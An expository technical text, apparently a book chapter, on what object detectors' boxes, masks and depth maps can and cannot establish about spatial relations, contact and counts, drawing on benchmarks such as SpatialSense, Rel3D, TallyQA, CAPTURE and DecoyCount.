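Boxes alone can indicate which of two objects on a flat floor is nearer. The nearer object meets the floor lower in the picture, so its box has the lower bottom edge. C's box ends at 420 and A's at 400, so C is probably nearer. This method fails for anything not standing on the floor. B's box ends at 300, which would make B the farthest of the three, but a person on a ladder may be right in front of the camera.

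A depth model replaces this rule with an estimate. Ultralytics' *Visual Reasoning*, an entry in the company's online glossary, gives a short program for the question "Is anyone closer to the camera than the bus?" The program runs YOLO26's detection and depth models on the same photograph, takes the median depth inside each box, and lists every person whose median depth is less than the bus's. Each step is simple, and a user can trace the answer to specific boxes and depths.

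The median depth within the box works for a bus because a bus fills most of its box. It would work poorly for the ladder because the rails and rungs cover only a small part of the box. The median would probably be the depth of whatever is visible through the gaps, such as the wall or person B. Taking the median over the ladder's mask avoids this.

### Is person B on the ladder?

The overlap rule would return yes, since 92 percent of B's box is inside the ladder's, but it would also return yes if B were standing behind the ladder.

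Some extra geometry can rule out one possibility. Suppose the camera is 1.6 metres above flat ground and the horizon crosses the photograph at 150. An object that stands on the ground then has a height of roughly

1.6 × (bottom − top) / (bottom − 150) metres

For A, this gives 1.6 × 280 / 250 = 1.79 metres, a normal height. For B, it gives 1.6 × 240 / 150 = 2.56 metres. B is therefore almost certainly standing on something, but the boxes do not show what it is.

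Two different scenes can produce the same labels and boxes. In one, B is climbing the ladder with bent knees and measures 1.42 metres from head to foot. In the other, B is standing upright, 1.79 metres tall, on a scaffold platform about a quarter farther from the camera than the ladder. B's box can be (300, 60, 370, 300) in both scenes, and the detector has no class for scaffolding, so it cannot label the platform.

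Masks may help because they show which object hides the other. If B's body covers the rungs, B is in front of them and can't be on a platform behind the ladder. But if the camera faces the back of the ladder, the rungs cross B's body whether B is climbing the far side or standing on the platform. An outline with bent knees would suggest climbing, but not reliably, since people also crouch on platforms.

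A depth map distinguishes these two scenes. If the ladder is 3.6 metres away, B is about 3.6 metres away when climbing it and about 4.5 metres away when standing on the platform.

If the platform were moved forward until its edge was directly behind a rung and level with it, B's boots could be on either the rung or the platform edge. In both cases they would be within a few centimetres of the ladder's depth, a difference that a single-camera estimate is unlikely to resolve. A more accurate depth map might still not show which one the boots are on, because it records only the nearest visible surface at each pixel. The sole of a boot and the top of a rung face each other, so no pixel measures the gap between them. Someone looking at the photograph might notice the end of the platform sticking out past the ladder, or a shadow under the boot.

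Contact is not enough either, since B could be standing on the platform with one hand on the ladder, touching it without being supported by it. The word "on" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a cup on a table, a book on a shelf or a picture on a wall. The definition Wen and colleagues use requires one object to be on top of the other and touching it, which excludes anything attached to the side. A program needs to know which sense the question uses.

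Researchers train separate models to detect contact. *Detecting Human-Object Contact in Images* (2023) reports that no suitable dataset existed for contact between the whole body and its surroundings. The project built one, partly from three-dimensional scans and partly from areas that annotators outlined by hand, and trained a detector that marks where contact occurs and which body part is involved. *Pi-HOC* (2026) starts with ordinary boxes for people and objects, then uses the image to predict, for every person-object pair, which of 6,890 points on a model of the person's body are touching the object.

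Even with masks, judging contact requires careful rules. *WHOLE* (2026), which reconstructs hands and objects from video, gives a vision-language model an image with coloured masks and asks which object a hand is touching. Under its instructions, the masks must meet at a plausible place, such as the fingertips or palm. A hand hovering near an object doesn't count, and the model should answer "no contact" when in doubt.

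### Whose left?

The answer to "Is B to A's left?" depends on which way A is facing. If B is to the right of A in the picture, B is on A's left when A faces the camera and on A's right when A faces away. A's box can be the same in both cases.

With more information, the calculation is short. Use ground coordinates in which *x* increases to the right of the picture and *z* increases away from the camera. If A is at (*x*₁, *z*₁) and faces in the direction (*u*, *v*), then an object at (*x*₂, *z*₂) is to A's left when

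*u*(*z*₂ − *z*₁) − *v*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) > 0

When A faces the camera, the direction is (0, −1) and the expression reduces to *x*₂ − *x*₁, so anything farther right in the scene is on A's left. When A faces the right edge of the picture, the direction is (1, 0) and the answer depends only on depth. A pose-estimation model can supply a rough direction for people. For example, if A's left shoulder appears to the right of A's right shoulder, A is facing the camera.

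"To the left of the car" can mean the car's own left or the viewer's. In *Rel3D*, Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied which one people choose by asking crowd workers to arrange two objects in a three-dimensional scene to match a phrase such as "person to the left of car", without mentioning a viewpoint. The workers then saw the scene from another angle and said whether the phrase was still true. A worker who said yes had used the car's own left. The choice depended on both the object and the relation. People treated "left" and "right" similarly (the correlation across objects was 0.79), but "in front of" and "behind" less so (0.4), and for cameras they treated "in front of" and "behind" very differently.

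Robots run into the same ambiguity. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) gives the example of finding free space "to the right of the chair". The target area changes completely if "right" means the right of someone sitting in the chair. The model in that report usually used the camera's view, and explaining in the prompt how to convert between views did not reliably change this. *LeRF* (2026) trains a model to draw the chair's own front, left and up directions on the image before it answers. For a tree, which has no front, only the viewer's left makes sense. A program cannot determine which viewpoint the speaker meant from additional detector output.

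### How far names and boxes go

*SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) measured how well a program can judge spatial relations without seeing the image. Its dataset has 17,498 statements, such as "cat on tree", about 11,569 photographs. The statements use nine relations, and half of the statements for each relation are true. The program decides whether a statement is true from the names and boxes of the two objects. Both are supplied, so detection errors don't affect the results.

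Annotators wrote the statements by playing a game. An annotator chose two objects in a photograph and entered a relation between them, either a true one that sounded unlikely or a false one that sounded plausible. A simple program then used the objects' names and the positions of the annotator's two clicks to guess whether the statement was true. If it guessed correctly, the annotator had to try again.

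| Input to the program | Correct |
|---|---|
| Names only | 60.1% |
| Boxes only | 68.8% |
| Names and boxes | 71.1% |
| Best model that also saw the image | 71.3% |
| People looking at the photograph | 94.6% |

Guessing would get 50 percent, so the boxes contain useful information, but accuracy using only the boxes is still about 26 points below human accuracy. The best image model scored only 0.2 points higher than a program using just names and boxes. Yang and colleagues found that the image models tended to make the same mistakes as the box-only program, which suggests that the models relied on the boxes too.

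The game was designed to produce statements that are hard to judge from boxes alone, so the 68.8 percent score is a poor guide to how often boxes fail on everyday questions. With datasets of equal size, the box-only program scored 65.2 percent on statements from the game and 71.3 percent on statements that annotators chose freely.

The results for single relations look odd at first. Boxes were better at judging "on" than "to the left of", although left is the relation that a formula can compute. The annotators often beat the program by using a person's or a car's own left. Wen and colleagues later wrote a precise definition for each relation and relabelled 7,254 of the statements, with left and right always judged from the viewer's position. They then trained a new box-only program on the result, SpatialSense+:

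| Relation | Boxes, SpatialSense | Boxes, SpatialSense+ | People, SpatialSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 66.3% | 91.6% | 88.8% |
| to the right of | 74.7% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| above | 58.0% | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| in front of | 63.1% | 71.0% | 95.8% |
| on | 76.0% | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| in | 70.7% | 71.0% | 95.0% |
| next to | 62.0% | 65.8% | 94.5% |

If the viewpoint is fixed, boxes are nearly enough to determine left and right. They are poor for "on" and "in" because they don't record contact or enclosure, and defining the words more clearly doesn't add that information. "Next to" is hard partly because it requires that nothing stands between the two objects, and the program receives only the boxes for those two. A full object list would help if the detector has a class for whatever is in between.

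Wen and colleagues also trained RelatiViT, a network that uses the image. It averaged 80.0 percent on SpatialSense+, compared with 77.6 percent for boxes. Most of the improvement came from relations that involve depth, such as "in front of", where the score rose from 71.0 to 79.8 percent.

Rel3D, the dataset of arranged scenes, gives a cleaner test. Workers built scenes in which a relation was true and, in a separate task, moved or rotated one object just enough to make it false. Since the same two objects appear in both versions, a program that knows only their names scores exactly 50 percent. A program given only their boxes scored 74.1 percent, but moving an object usually changes its box, so most of these are not minimal pairs for a detector. When Goyal and colleagues gave a program the true position, size and orientation of both objects in three dimensions, it scored 85.0 percent. People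 scored 94.3 percent.

So a gap of about nine points remained even with perfect depth and orientation. One reason is that the program treated each object as a solid cuboid. It counted the space under a television screen, beside the stand, as part of the television, so it rejected some positions where a ball was under the television. People also disagree about some scenes, such as whether the front of a twisted body is where the face points or where the chest points.

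The results that Wen and colleagues report for individual Rel3D relations follow the order of the table at the start of this section:

| Relation in Rel3D | Boxes only | RelatiViT |
|---|---|---|
| to the viewer's left | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| leaning against | 70.0% | 80.8% |
| touching | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| to the object's own left | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| facing towards | 53.5% | 64.0% |

For "facing towards", boxes are barely better than guessing.

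### When a high score reflects typical scenes

On other datasets, a program given only object names or boxes can score much higher. Yang and colleagues found that in Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with annotated relations, 89 percent of the spatial relations involving a table have something "on" the table. A program given only the names of two objects chose the correct relation 76 percent of the time.

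A program that predicts spatial relations from a list of labeled boxes has learned how objects are usually arranged. If the list contains a cup and a table with overlapping boxes, "on" is the most likely answer and is usually right, but it is wrong when someone is holding the cup above the table.

CV-Bench, a benchmark for vision-language models, includes 600 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (2026) reports that choosing the box with the lower bottom edge answers 85.3 percent of them correctly. *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning* (2026) divides the questions into 512 where that rule is right and 88 where it is wrong. The rule's overall accuracy therefore depends entirely on how many unusual scenes the benchmark contains. People often ask a question because they suspect something unusual. A safety manager who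 asks whether B is really on the ladder would learn nothing from a program that returns yes whenever a person's box overlaps a ladder's.

A model can also guess some CV-Bench answers from the object names alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. When they trained a text-only language model on part of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, its score rose from 47.3 to 60.3 without any images. Newer benchmarks vary widely in how well a model can score from the text alone. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given only the text, scored from 2 points below chance to 42 points above it across 12 other spatial benchmarks.

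One remedy is to balance the questions. 3DCueBench, introduced in *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, has 800 questions about depth and distance, and simple rules about image position favour the wrong answer in exactly half of them. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) moves two objects around the walls of a computer-generated tunnel while keeping their depths fixed, so either object can be higher in the picture regardless of which is farther away. *CueClash* (2026) balances five relations in a similar way.

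The box-only score from 2019, 68.8 percent, is still a useful check on claims of progress. *RelateAnything* (2026), which presents a fast model for predicting relations, cites this baseline and warns that a similar score for its own model is not evidence of visual spatial reasoning. It also reports that results on one test of whether the model used the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.81, depending only on the learning rate, a training setting. A single favourable result on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

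### A plant around a light bulb

Two scenes can contain the same kinds of objects in opposite relations. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of photographs with captions that use the same words in a different order. In one pair, one photograph shows some plants surrounding a light bulb and the other shows a light bulb surrounding some plants. Both photographs have the same object labels, "plants" and "light bulb".

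These two photographs have the same labels, but the locations of the boxes are enough to tell them apart. If a detector draws one box around the plants, the bulb's box is inside it in the first photograph and around it in the second. Masks also distinguish them. In the first, the plants' mask has a gap where the bulb is, and in the second, it lies within the bulb's outline.

Neither boxes nor masks establish that one object surrounds another. If someone holds an empty glass bulb in front of a small plant and the whole plant is visible through the glass, the plant's mask lies within the bulb's outline, just as it would if the plant were growing inside. Similarly, a bulb hanging in front of a hedge leaves a bulb-shaped gap in the hedge's mask, whether or not there are leaves on the near side of the bulb. Depth might distinguish the hedge scenes, but it is less reliable for the glass bulb because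 the depth at a transparent pixel could refer to either the glass or the plant behind it.

Other Winoground pairs are much simpler. One contrasts three people and two windows with two people and three windows, which a program can distinguish by counting rows in an object list. Vision-language models in 2022 still did badly on the benchmark as a whole. To get credit for a pair, a model had to prefer the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The best model did this for 14.5 percent of pairs, compared with 16.7 percent expected from random scores and 85.5 percent for people.

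*Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 69.75, and 91.38 with a procedure that looks for the best overall pairing of the two captions with the two images. The second score is higher than the human score, but the comparison is uneven because the people in the original study saw one image and one caption at a time.

### Models that output relations

One way to add the relations missing from the object list is to train a network to predict them, a task called scene-graph generation. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) defines the output as labelled boxes plus a set of relations, each linking two boxes with a predicate such as "on", "wearing" or "carrying". For the building site, the output might include (person A, wearing, helmet 1) and (person B, on, ladder).

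*Salience-SGG* (2026) explains that many systems work in two stages. A detector finds the objects, and a second network assigns each ordered pair a predicate or "no relation". Six objects give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, since "person on ladder" differs from "ladder on person". The second network can use image features from the area around both objects, so it can in principle distinguish two scenes with identical boxes. A program can then read the relations directly. In the helmet question, the "wearing" relations would supply the missing input for `filter_wearing`.

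Predicates are usually chosen before training. The standard version of Visual Genome has 150 object classes and 50 predicates, and *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) still uses it. A relation outside the 50 cannot appear in the output. Some predicates also overlap, and Zellers and colleagues mention confusion between "wearing" and "wears" as a common error.

The predicates are also very uneven in frequency. *SGG-R³* (2026) gives the following breakdown:

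| Predicates, by frequency | Share of all relations |
|---|---|
| 15 most common | 94.60% |
| 15 in the middle | 3.95% |
| 20 rarest | 1.45% |

A model can often guess how two objects are related from their labels alone. Zellers and colleagues found that the most frequent predicate for a given pair of labels was correct 70 percent of the time, and that the five most frequent included the right one 97 percent of the time. They built a baseline that looks up the most frequent predicate for each pair. Given correct boxes and labels, it recovered 64.1 percent of the annotated relations in its top 100 predictions for each image. Their full network, which used the image, recovered 67.1 percent.

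The lookup would return the same relation for person B whether B was on the ladder or on the platform behind it. A trained network could do better, but if it has mostly learned the same frequencies, the entry (person B, on, ladder) may reflect how people and ladders are usually related, and the output would not show whether it does.

The usual score, recall, hides this problem. Recall at 100 is the share of annotated relations that appear among a model's 100 most confident predictions. Researchers use it because the annotations are incomplete, so a prediction that matches no annotation may still be true. A model that found every relation with one of the 15 common predicates and none of the others would have a recall of 94.6 percent. Its mean recall, the average of the recall for each predicate, would be 15/50, or 30 percent. *SceneProp* (2025) reports that SpeaQ, a strong scene-graph model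 that has to find the objects itself, has a recall at 100 of 35.5 percent but a mean recall of 17.5 percent.

Several methods reduce the bias towards common predicates. One gives each predicate a weight of max{(*η*/*f*)^*δ*, 1}, where *f* is its frequency in the training data and *η* and *δ* are adjustable settings. Rarer predicates get larger weights. Another method, which *QPredSGG* (2026) summarises, corrects the predictions after training by estimating how much of each comes from general scene statistics. Both can raise mean recall, but they usually lower ordinary recall somewhat, because a model that predicts "standing on" more often will sometimes predict it where the annotator wrote "on".

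Recent systems try to remove the fixed list by accepting predicates as text. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (2026) tests a model on predicates absent from its training set. Recall on the rarest of these was about 7 percent, compared with zero for the earlier method the model builds on. *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands* (2026), a robotics project, found boxes sufficient for a fixed set of rule-based relations but not for the varied ways people describe where things are. For those, it outlines two objects in the image and prompts a vision-language model to describe how they are related.

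## Counting: where detection succeeds and where it fails

Of the site manager's four questions, "How many people are there?" suits a detector best. The answer is the number of rows labelled "person", and finding it requires no information about depth, colour or relations between objects. Detectors now count many kinds of object well. But small detection errors add up quickly in a count, and many counting questions are about only some objects of a given kind, or about objects that have no box.

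### From boxes to a number

Counting by detection adds one step to the detector's usual process: after thresholding and duplicate removal, a program takes the size of the remaining set. For a class *c* and a threshold *t*:

count(*c*) = number of boxes with label *c* and score ≥ *t* left after duplicate removal

The count depends on the threshold. In the earlier scoring example, the detector returned four "person" boxes for the building site, one of them around a cement mixer:

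| Threshold | Boxes kept | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A (0.95), C (0.90) | 2 |
| 0.5 | A, C, cement mixer (0.60) | 3 |
| 0.3 | A, C, cement mixer, B (0.40) | 4 |

The true count is 3. A threshold of 0.5 also gives 3, but from the wrong objects, and no threshold selects exactly the three people. The detector's average precision of 0.92 doesn't reveal this, because it depends on the order of the detections, not on any one cutoff. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, make a similar complaint about average precision, and their own measure includes only predictions with a confidence above 0.5.

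Duplicate removal can also delete a real person's box. Suppose one worker stands partly behind another, and their boxes are (100, 120, 180, 400) and (120, 125, 200, 405). The IoU is 0.58, so a suppression limit of 0.5 deletes the second worker's box. A limit of 0.7 keeps both workers, but it would also keep a loose second box around the first worker if that box had an IoU of 0.6 with the original. YOLO26 can run without this step, but it can still miss a worker or return one twice.

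### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector finds each object with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never reports a false one. It counts *n* objects exactly only if it finds all of them:

P(exact count) = *p*ⁿ

| Objects in the photograph | Exact count, *p* = 0.95 | Exact count, *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

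To count 30 objects exactly nine times out of ten, the detector could miss only about one object in 285.

The size of the error grows more slowly. With 30 objects and *p* = 0.95, the detector finds 28.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. That is good enough to estimate the size of a crowd, but not to check that all 30 workers have left a building.

If the same detector also returns an average of 1.5 false boxes per photograph, scattered at random, it gets the exact count for 30 objects more often, 24 percent of the time instead of 21, because a false box sometimes makes up for a missed object. But the list of detected objects is now less accurate, so any answer about which of the 30 are wearing helmets will be less reliable.

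Real errors are not independent, because a dark or crowded photograph makes many objects hard to find at once. If *p* is 0.99 in half the photographs and 0.91 in the other half, the average is still 0.95, but the detector counts 30 objects correctly about 40 percent of the time. The 21 percent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any particular detector.

Models that answer in text without listing boxes also have difficulty counting large numbers of objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that every model tested became steadily less accurate as the number of objects rose.

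### TallyQA and the DETECT baseline

"How many dogs are there?" and "How many dogs are eating?" are worded similarly, but the second, like the helmet question, needs an extra filter.

Acharya, Kafle and Kanan (2018) called the first kind of question simple and the second kind complex, and built a dataset, *TallyQA*, to test them separately. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of simple questions, so a system could score well on them without being able to filter.

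The simple test questions came from existing datasets. Under a set of language rules, a question counted as simple if it had only one noun and no adjectives or adverbs once phrases such as "in the photo" were removed. The complex test questions came from a new set that about 800 crowd workers wrote and Acharya and colleagues checked by hand. The test has 22,991 simple and 15,598 complex questions.

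Crowd workers were instructed to write questions that required checking an attribute as well as counting objects. They could ask "How many men are wearing glasses?" only if the photograph showed at least one man with glasses and at least one without. For questions with the answer zero, they asked about an absent attribute, such as "How many dogs have spots?" for a photograph of a dog without spots.

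One baseline, DETECT, is almost exactly counting by detection. It uses only the first noun in the question, matches it to the class closest in meaning among those the YOLOv2 detector had learned, and returns the number of boxes for that class.

| Method | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "one" | 53.5% | 43.9% |
| Network that sees only the question | 44.6% | 39.1% |
| DETECT | 50.6% | 15.0% |
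| MUTAN, a general question-answering network | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| RCN, the network built for TallyQA | 71.8% | 56.2% |

DETECT did worse on both parts than always giving the same answer. On simple questions, the likely causes are missed objects, false boxes and nouns with no matching class. If a question is about an object that YOLOv2 was not trained to detect, DETECT counts objects in the class with the closest name.

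The collapse on complex questions has a different cause, and a better detector would not have prevented it. If two men are wearing glasses and three are not, the answer to "How many men are wearing glasses?" is 2, but there are 5 men. If the only dog has no spots, the answer to "How many dogs have spots?" is 0, but there is 1 dog. Whenever a question follows the instructions given to the crowd workers, the number of objects named by its first noun is larger than the answer. A perfect detector used to count those objects would get every such question wrong. DETECT's 15 percent probably came largely from detection errors that happened to produce the right number and from questions that didn't follow the instructions.

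In the published examples, DETECT correctly counted two giraffes. It overcounted when asked about chairs with a girl sitting on them, returning 7 instead of 1, and players in red uniforms, returning 11 instead of 3.

The crowd workers chose cases in which the filter mattered, so 15 percent is not an estimate of how often box counting fails on everyday questions. For example, if every man in a photograph is wearing glasses, counting all the men gives the right answer to "How many men are wearing glasses?"

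### Comparing every region with every other

RCN, the relational counting network, does more than count the boxes that the detector Faster R-CNN finds. It takes an average of 31 detected regions per image, with the detector's internal features for each, and adds 16 patches from a four-by-four grid covering the whole image. The patches supply background that a detector usually doesn't box, such as the grass in the question "How many dogs are laying in the grass?"

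A small network *G* then examines every pair of regions together with the question, and the results are added up:

*R*(*O*, *O*) = *F*( Σ *G*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *s*ᵢⱼ, *Q*) ), summed over all pairs *i*, *j*

Here *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are the features of two regions, *Q* is the encoded question, and *F* is another small network. The term *s*ᵢⱼ contains the two regions' positions, their IoU and a measure of how similar they look, which can help the network learn to ignore duplicate boxes. A second sum, *R*(*O*, *B*), pairs each region with each background patch. A final network predicts the count from both sums.

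Comparing pairs of regions takes little computation because there are few regions. RCN makes about 1,466 comparisons per question, while comparing all pairs of positions on a typical 14-by-14 feature map would take 38,416.

Removing the background patches cut accuracy on complex questions from 56.2 to 51.8 percent, and on simple ones from 71.8 to 69.4. On complex questions with position words such as "left" and "near", RCN scored 6.4 points higher than the best previous method that Acharya and colleagues could test. These results support the idea that comparing regions helps, but on complex questions overall, RCN was only about 12 points better than a program that always answers "one".

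RCN also uses the detector's internal features, so its success doesn't show that labels and boxes were enough.

### Named kinds of object

Detectors have since become much better at the task DETECT was meant for. SAM 3 accepts a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object, so a program can count the masks. The program no longer has to find the nearest class in a fixed list. The phrase can also include an adjective, as in "striped cat", which makes some complex questions simple.

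Carion and colleagues compared SAM 3 with other models on two counting benchmarks. The number in brackets is the average size of the error:

| Model | CountBench | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 93.8% (0.12) | 86.2% (0.21) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% (0.24) | 78.2% (0.38) |
| Molmo-72B | 92.4% (0.27) | 88.8% (0.17) |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86.7% (0.28) | 63.7% (0.61) |
| DINO-X | 82.9% (0.62) | 85.0% (0.21) |

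SAM 3 and DINO-X find objects, while the other three are vision-language models. SAM 3 is slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on CountBench, with errors half the size, and leads it by 8 points on PixMo-Count. Molmo does better than SAM 3 on PixMo-Count, but its developers also created that dataset and trained Molmo to point at the objects it counts. In November 2025, counting masks was about as accurate as asking a leading general model, or more accurate, and it also showed the user which objects the count included.

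Vision-language models have since improved at counting. Even a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores 88.0 percent on CountBenchQA, a question-and-answer version of CountBench, and 90.2 percent after the extra training described in *Counting Circuits* (2026). The best models' rapid progress is clearer on CountQA, a harder benchmark of cluttered photographs. When CountQA appeared in 2025, the best of 15 models scored 42.9 percent. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 84.0 percent by October 2026. Developers now tend to report scores on these newer benchmarks, so progress since TallyQA's 2018 scores is hard to measure directly.

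Some questions combine several counts. *HoloCount* (2026), a benchmark with 2,480 questions in 20 tasks, reports that vision-language models do much worse on analytical counting than on basic perception. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models struggled particularly when an image contained several types of object. A program with an object list can easily answer some of these questions. For "How many more helmets than ladders are there?", it counts each class and subtracts. The arithmetic is always right, but errors in either count carry over into the answer.

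### What counts as one object

Counting requires first deciding what to count. If a worker is reflected in a window, a detector may return two "person" boxes. This is not exactly a detection error, because the reflection looks like a person, but the site manager wants the number of workers. The detector's output doesn't distinguish a reflection from a second worker standing behind the glass.

Zhang and colleagues built DecoyCount from 1,586 images that each suggest a particular wrong count, which annotators recorded in advance. For example, six bottles may sit in packaging printed with the number 24, or the question may be about single items when the photograph shows them in packs. The six models tested scored between 17.1 and 43.1 percent, far below their scores on CountQA. The dataset includes only images that three leading models had all miscounted, so these scores measure performance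 on hard cases, not ordinary ones.

Each question also has a version with a hint, such as "Do not count mirrored objects". On images with reflections or pictures of objects, the hint raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 26 to 72 percent, so the model could evidently count the right objects in many of these images once it had the rule. On dense or irregular groups of objects, a hint to count one by one raised accuracy only from 59 to 61 percent. Just replacing "are there" with "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9 to 39.6 percent.

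A detector avoids some of these traps. For example, it counts six bottle boxes whatever number is printed on the packaging. But it is just as vulnerable to others, because a program can't apply a rule about reflections if the detector's list doesn't mark them. This may be why giving a vision-language model a segmenter helped only a little. When Zhang and colleagues added SAM 3 to an agent built on Qwen3.8 Flash-Next that could already run code, the agent's accuracy rose from 30.0 to 33.6 percent without hints and fell from 56.6 to 55.7 percent with them. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences below about 2 points could be noise.

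### Objects hidden behind something

A fully hidden object has no bounding box, but people can sometimes count it anyway. If something covers the corner of a tray of cups in neat rows, most people assume that the rows continue. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference in *CAPTURE*. They took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, covered part of each pattern with a black rectangle, and asked how many objects there would be in total if the pattern continued behind it. They also generated 1,250 simple images of dots and squares. They knew the correct totals because they had the original images.

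The error for each image is the difference between the true count *y* and the answer *ŷ*, divided by their sum:

error = 100 × |*y* − *ŷ*| / (*y* + *ŷ*)

In one photograph of 16 cups, GPT-4o answered 21, an error of 100 × 5 / 37 = 13.5 percent. The average errors on real photographs were:

| | Nothing covered | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Average of six vision-language models | 22.0% | 27.6% |
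| CountGD, a detection-based counter | 3.2% | 10.3% |

The people tested were three students who each saw a sample of the covered images, and CountGD's scores come from 149 photographs outside its training data. CountGD's error more than tripled on the covered photographs because it counts only visible objects, but it still beat every vision-language model on them. Those models date from about 2024 and often miscounted even the visible objects, so an exact count of those alone came closer to the total than the models' estimates of visible and hidden objects together.

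The visible boxes can be enough for the right answer if a program adds the assumption about the pattern. In one of the photographs, 12 cans stand in a grid, and the rectangle hides six of them. The visible cans have these coordinates:

(59, 43), (219, 38), (356, 43), (522, 36), (63, 180), (73, 335)

The horizontal positions fall into four groups, near 60, 220, 360 and 520, and the vertical positions fall into three, near 40, 180 and 335. Four columns times three rows gives 12. Counting only the visible cans gives 6, an error of 33 percent.

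Pothiraj and colleagues tried something similar by giving the models object coordinates as text. On photographs with some objects hidden, GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent when it was given the coordinates of the visible objects, and to 2.9 percent when it was given the coordinates of all the objects, including the hidden ones. An accurate object list therefore helped a language model considerably, and most of the error that remained with only the visible objects came from inferring the hidden ones.

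The can calculation would have failed if the rectangle had covered the whole bottom row, because the visible cans would have suggested only two rows. In an ordinary photograph, a can might also be missing from the hidden area, and nothing in the image would show it. CAPTURE avoids this second problem by telling everyone to assume that the pattern continues.

### Gaps in a pattern

A program can count missing items by subtracting the number detected from the number expected. If an egg carton has 12 places and the detector returns 11 eggs, the program reports one missing egg. But the detector returns no box for an empty place or for an egg it misses, so the program can't tell the two apart. If the detector finds each egg independently with probability 0.95, it misses at least one egg in 46 percent of full cartons, and the program wrongly reports a gap. Training the detector to recognise empty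 places would help, because the program could then report a missing egg only when the detector returns a box for an empty place.

Assuming that a pattern is complete gives the right total in CAPTURE but the wrong one in a group of DecoyCount images that show regular rows or grids. The six models answered 33.6 percent of these correctly on average, and about half of their wrong answers matched the number that annotators had predicted. A program needs evidence from the image to decide whether the pattern is complete.

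### Objects defined by what they are for

Answering "How many breakable items are there?" requires counting a group of objects for which no ordinary detector has a class. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPTICS, a benchmark of 1,080 such counting questions about 360 images, with answers from 0 to 10. Each image has one question about directly recognisable properties, one about a function or relation, and one about a hypothetical change to the scene.

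A program could answer some of these questions by combining the object list with a table of facts. To count mammals, it would look up which classes are mammals and count their boxes, which works because every dog is a mammal. Looking up function or material is less reliable because objects of the same class can differ. Refrigerators need electricity, but a lamp may burn oil, and a cup may be china or steel. The object list doesn't record these differences. The detector must also find every relevant kind of object, and COCO's 80 classes include cups and vases but not plates or mirrors.

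OPTICS didn't test detectors, but its results for vision-language models and people differ by property in a similar way:

| Property | Example | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | mammals | 44.4% | 86.0% |
| Relation | objects attached to the wall or ceiling | 41.3% | 77.5% |
| Function | breakable items | 38.2% | 73.8% |
| Physical | objects made of wood | 33.6% | 58.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored highest of the 12 models in the main test, at 39.9 percent overall. Its answer was within one of the correct count 72.8 percent of the time. Of three newer models Kolari and colleagues added, OpenAI's o3 did best, at 52.4 percent. People averaged 74 percent, but that average comes from two participants who answered 90 questions, so it could easily be off by several points.

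Most of the better models did slightly worse on direct recognition than on questions about function and relations. Kolari and colleagues conclude that perception, not reasoning, limits these models. But people also scored lower on recognition (70 percent) than on function and relations (78 percent), which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. The recognition questions may just be harder, since they include the ones about materials.

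Ambiguous wording, rather than vision, caused 16 of the 25 human mistakes that Kolari and colleagues examined, even though the questions had already been revised. Two annotators had answered the drafts independently and agreed on only 70 percent, and a third person had then rewritten or replaced the disputed ones. A typical problem is a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle. A perfect detector would find the knife, but someone would still have to decide whether it counts as a metal object.

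## Causes, predictions and counterfactuals

The site manager's fourth question, what would happen if someone moved the ladder, is about an event the camera never recorded. A video helps with some questions of this kind. Suppose a video of the site shows a bucket falling off a scaffold beside a stack of pipes, which then starts to roll. The manager could ask four kinds of question about it:

| Kind of question | Example | Needed in addition to tracked boxes |
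|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did the bucket hit the pipes? | Sometimes nothing, sometimes depth or contact |
| Why did it happen? | Did the bucket make the pipes roll? | Which events affect which |
| What will happen next? | Will the pipes reach the fence? | How the objects will go on moving |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Would the pipes have rolled if the bucket had missed? | How the objects would move in a situation that never occurred |

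A tracker links each object's boxes from frame to frame to produce a path for every object. With perfect paths, a program can work out which object moved first, how fast the pipes rolled and in which direction. But, as with person B and the ladder, it can't always tell whether the bucket touched the pipes.

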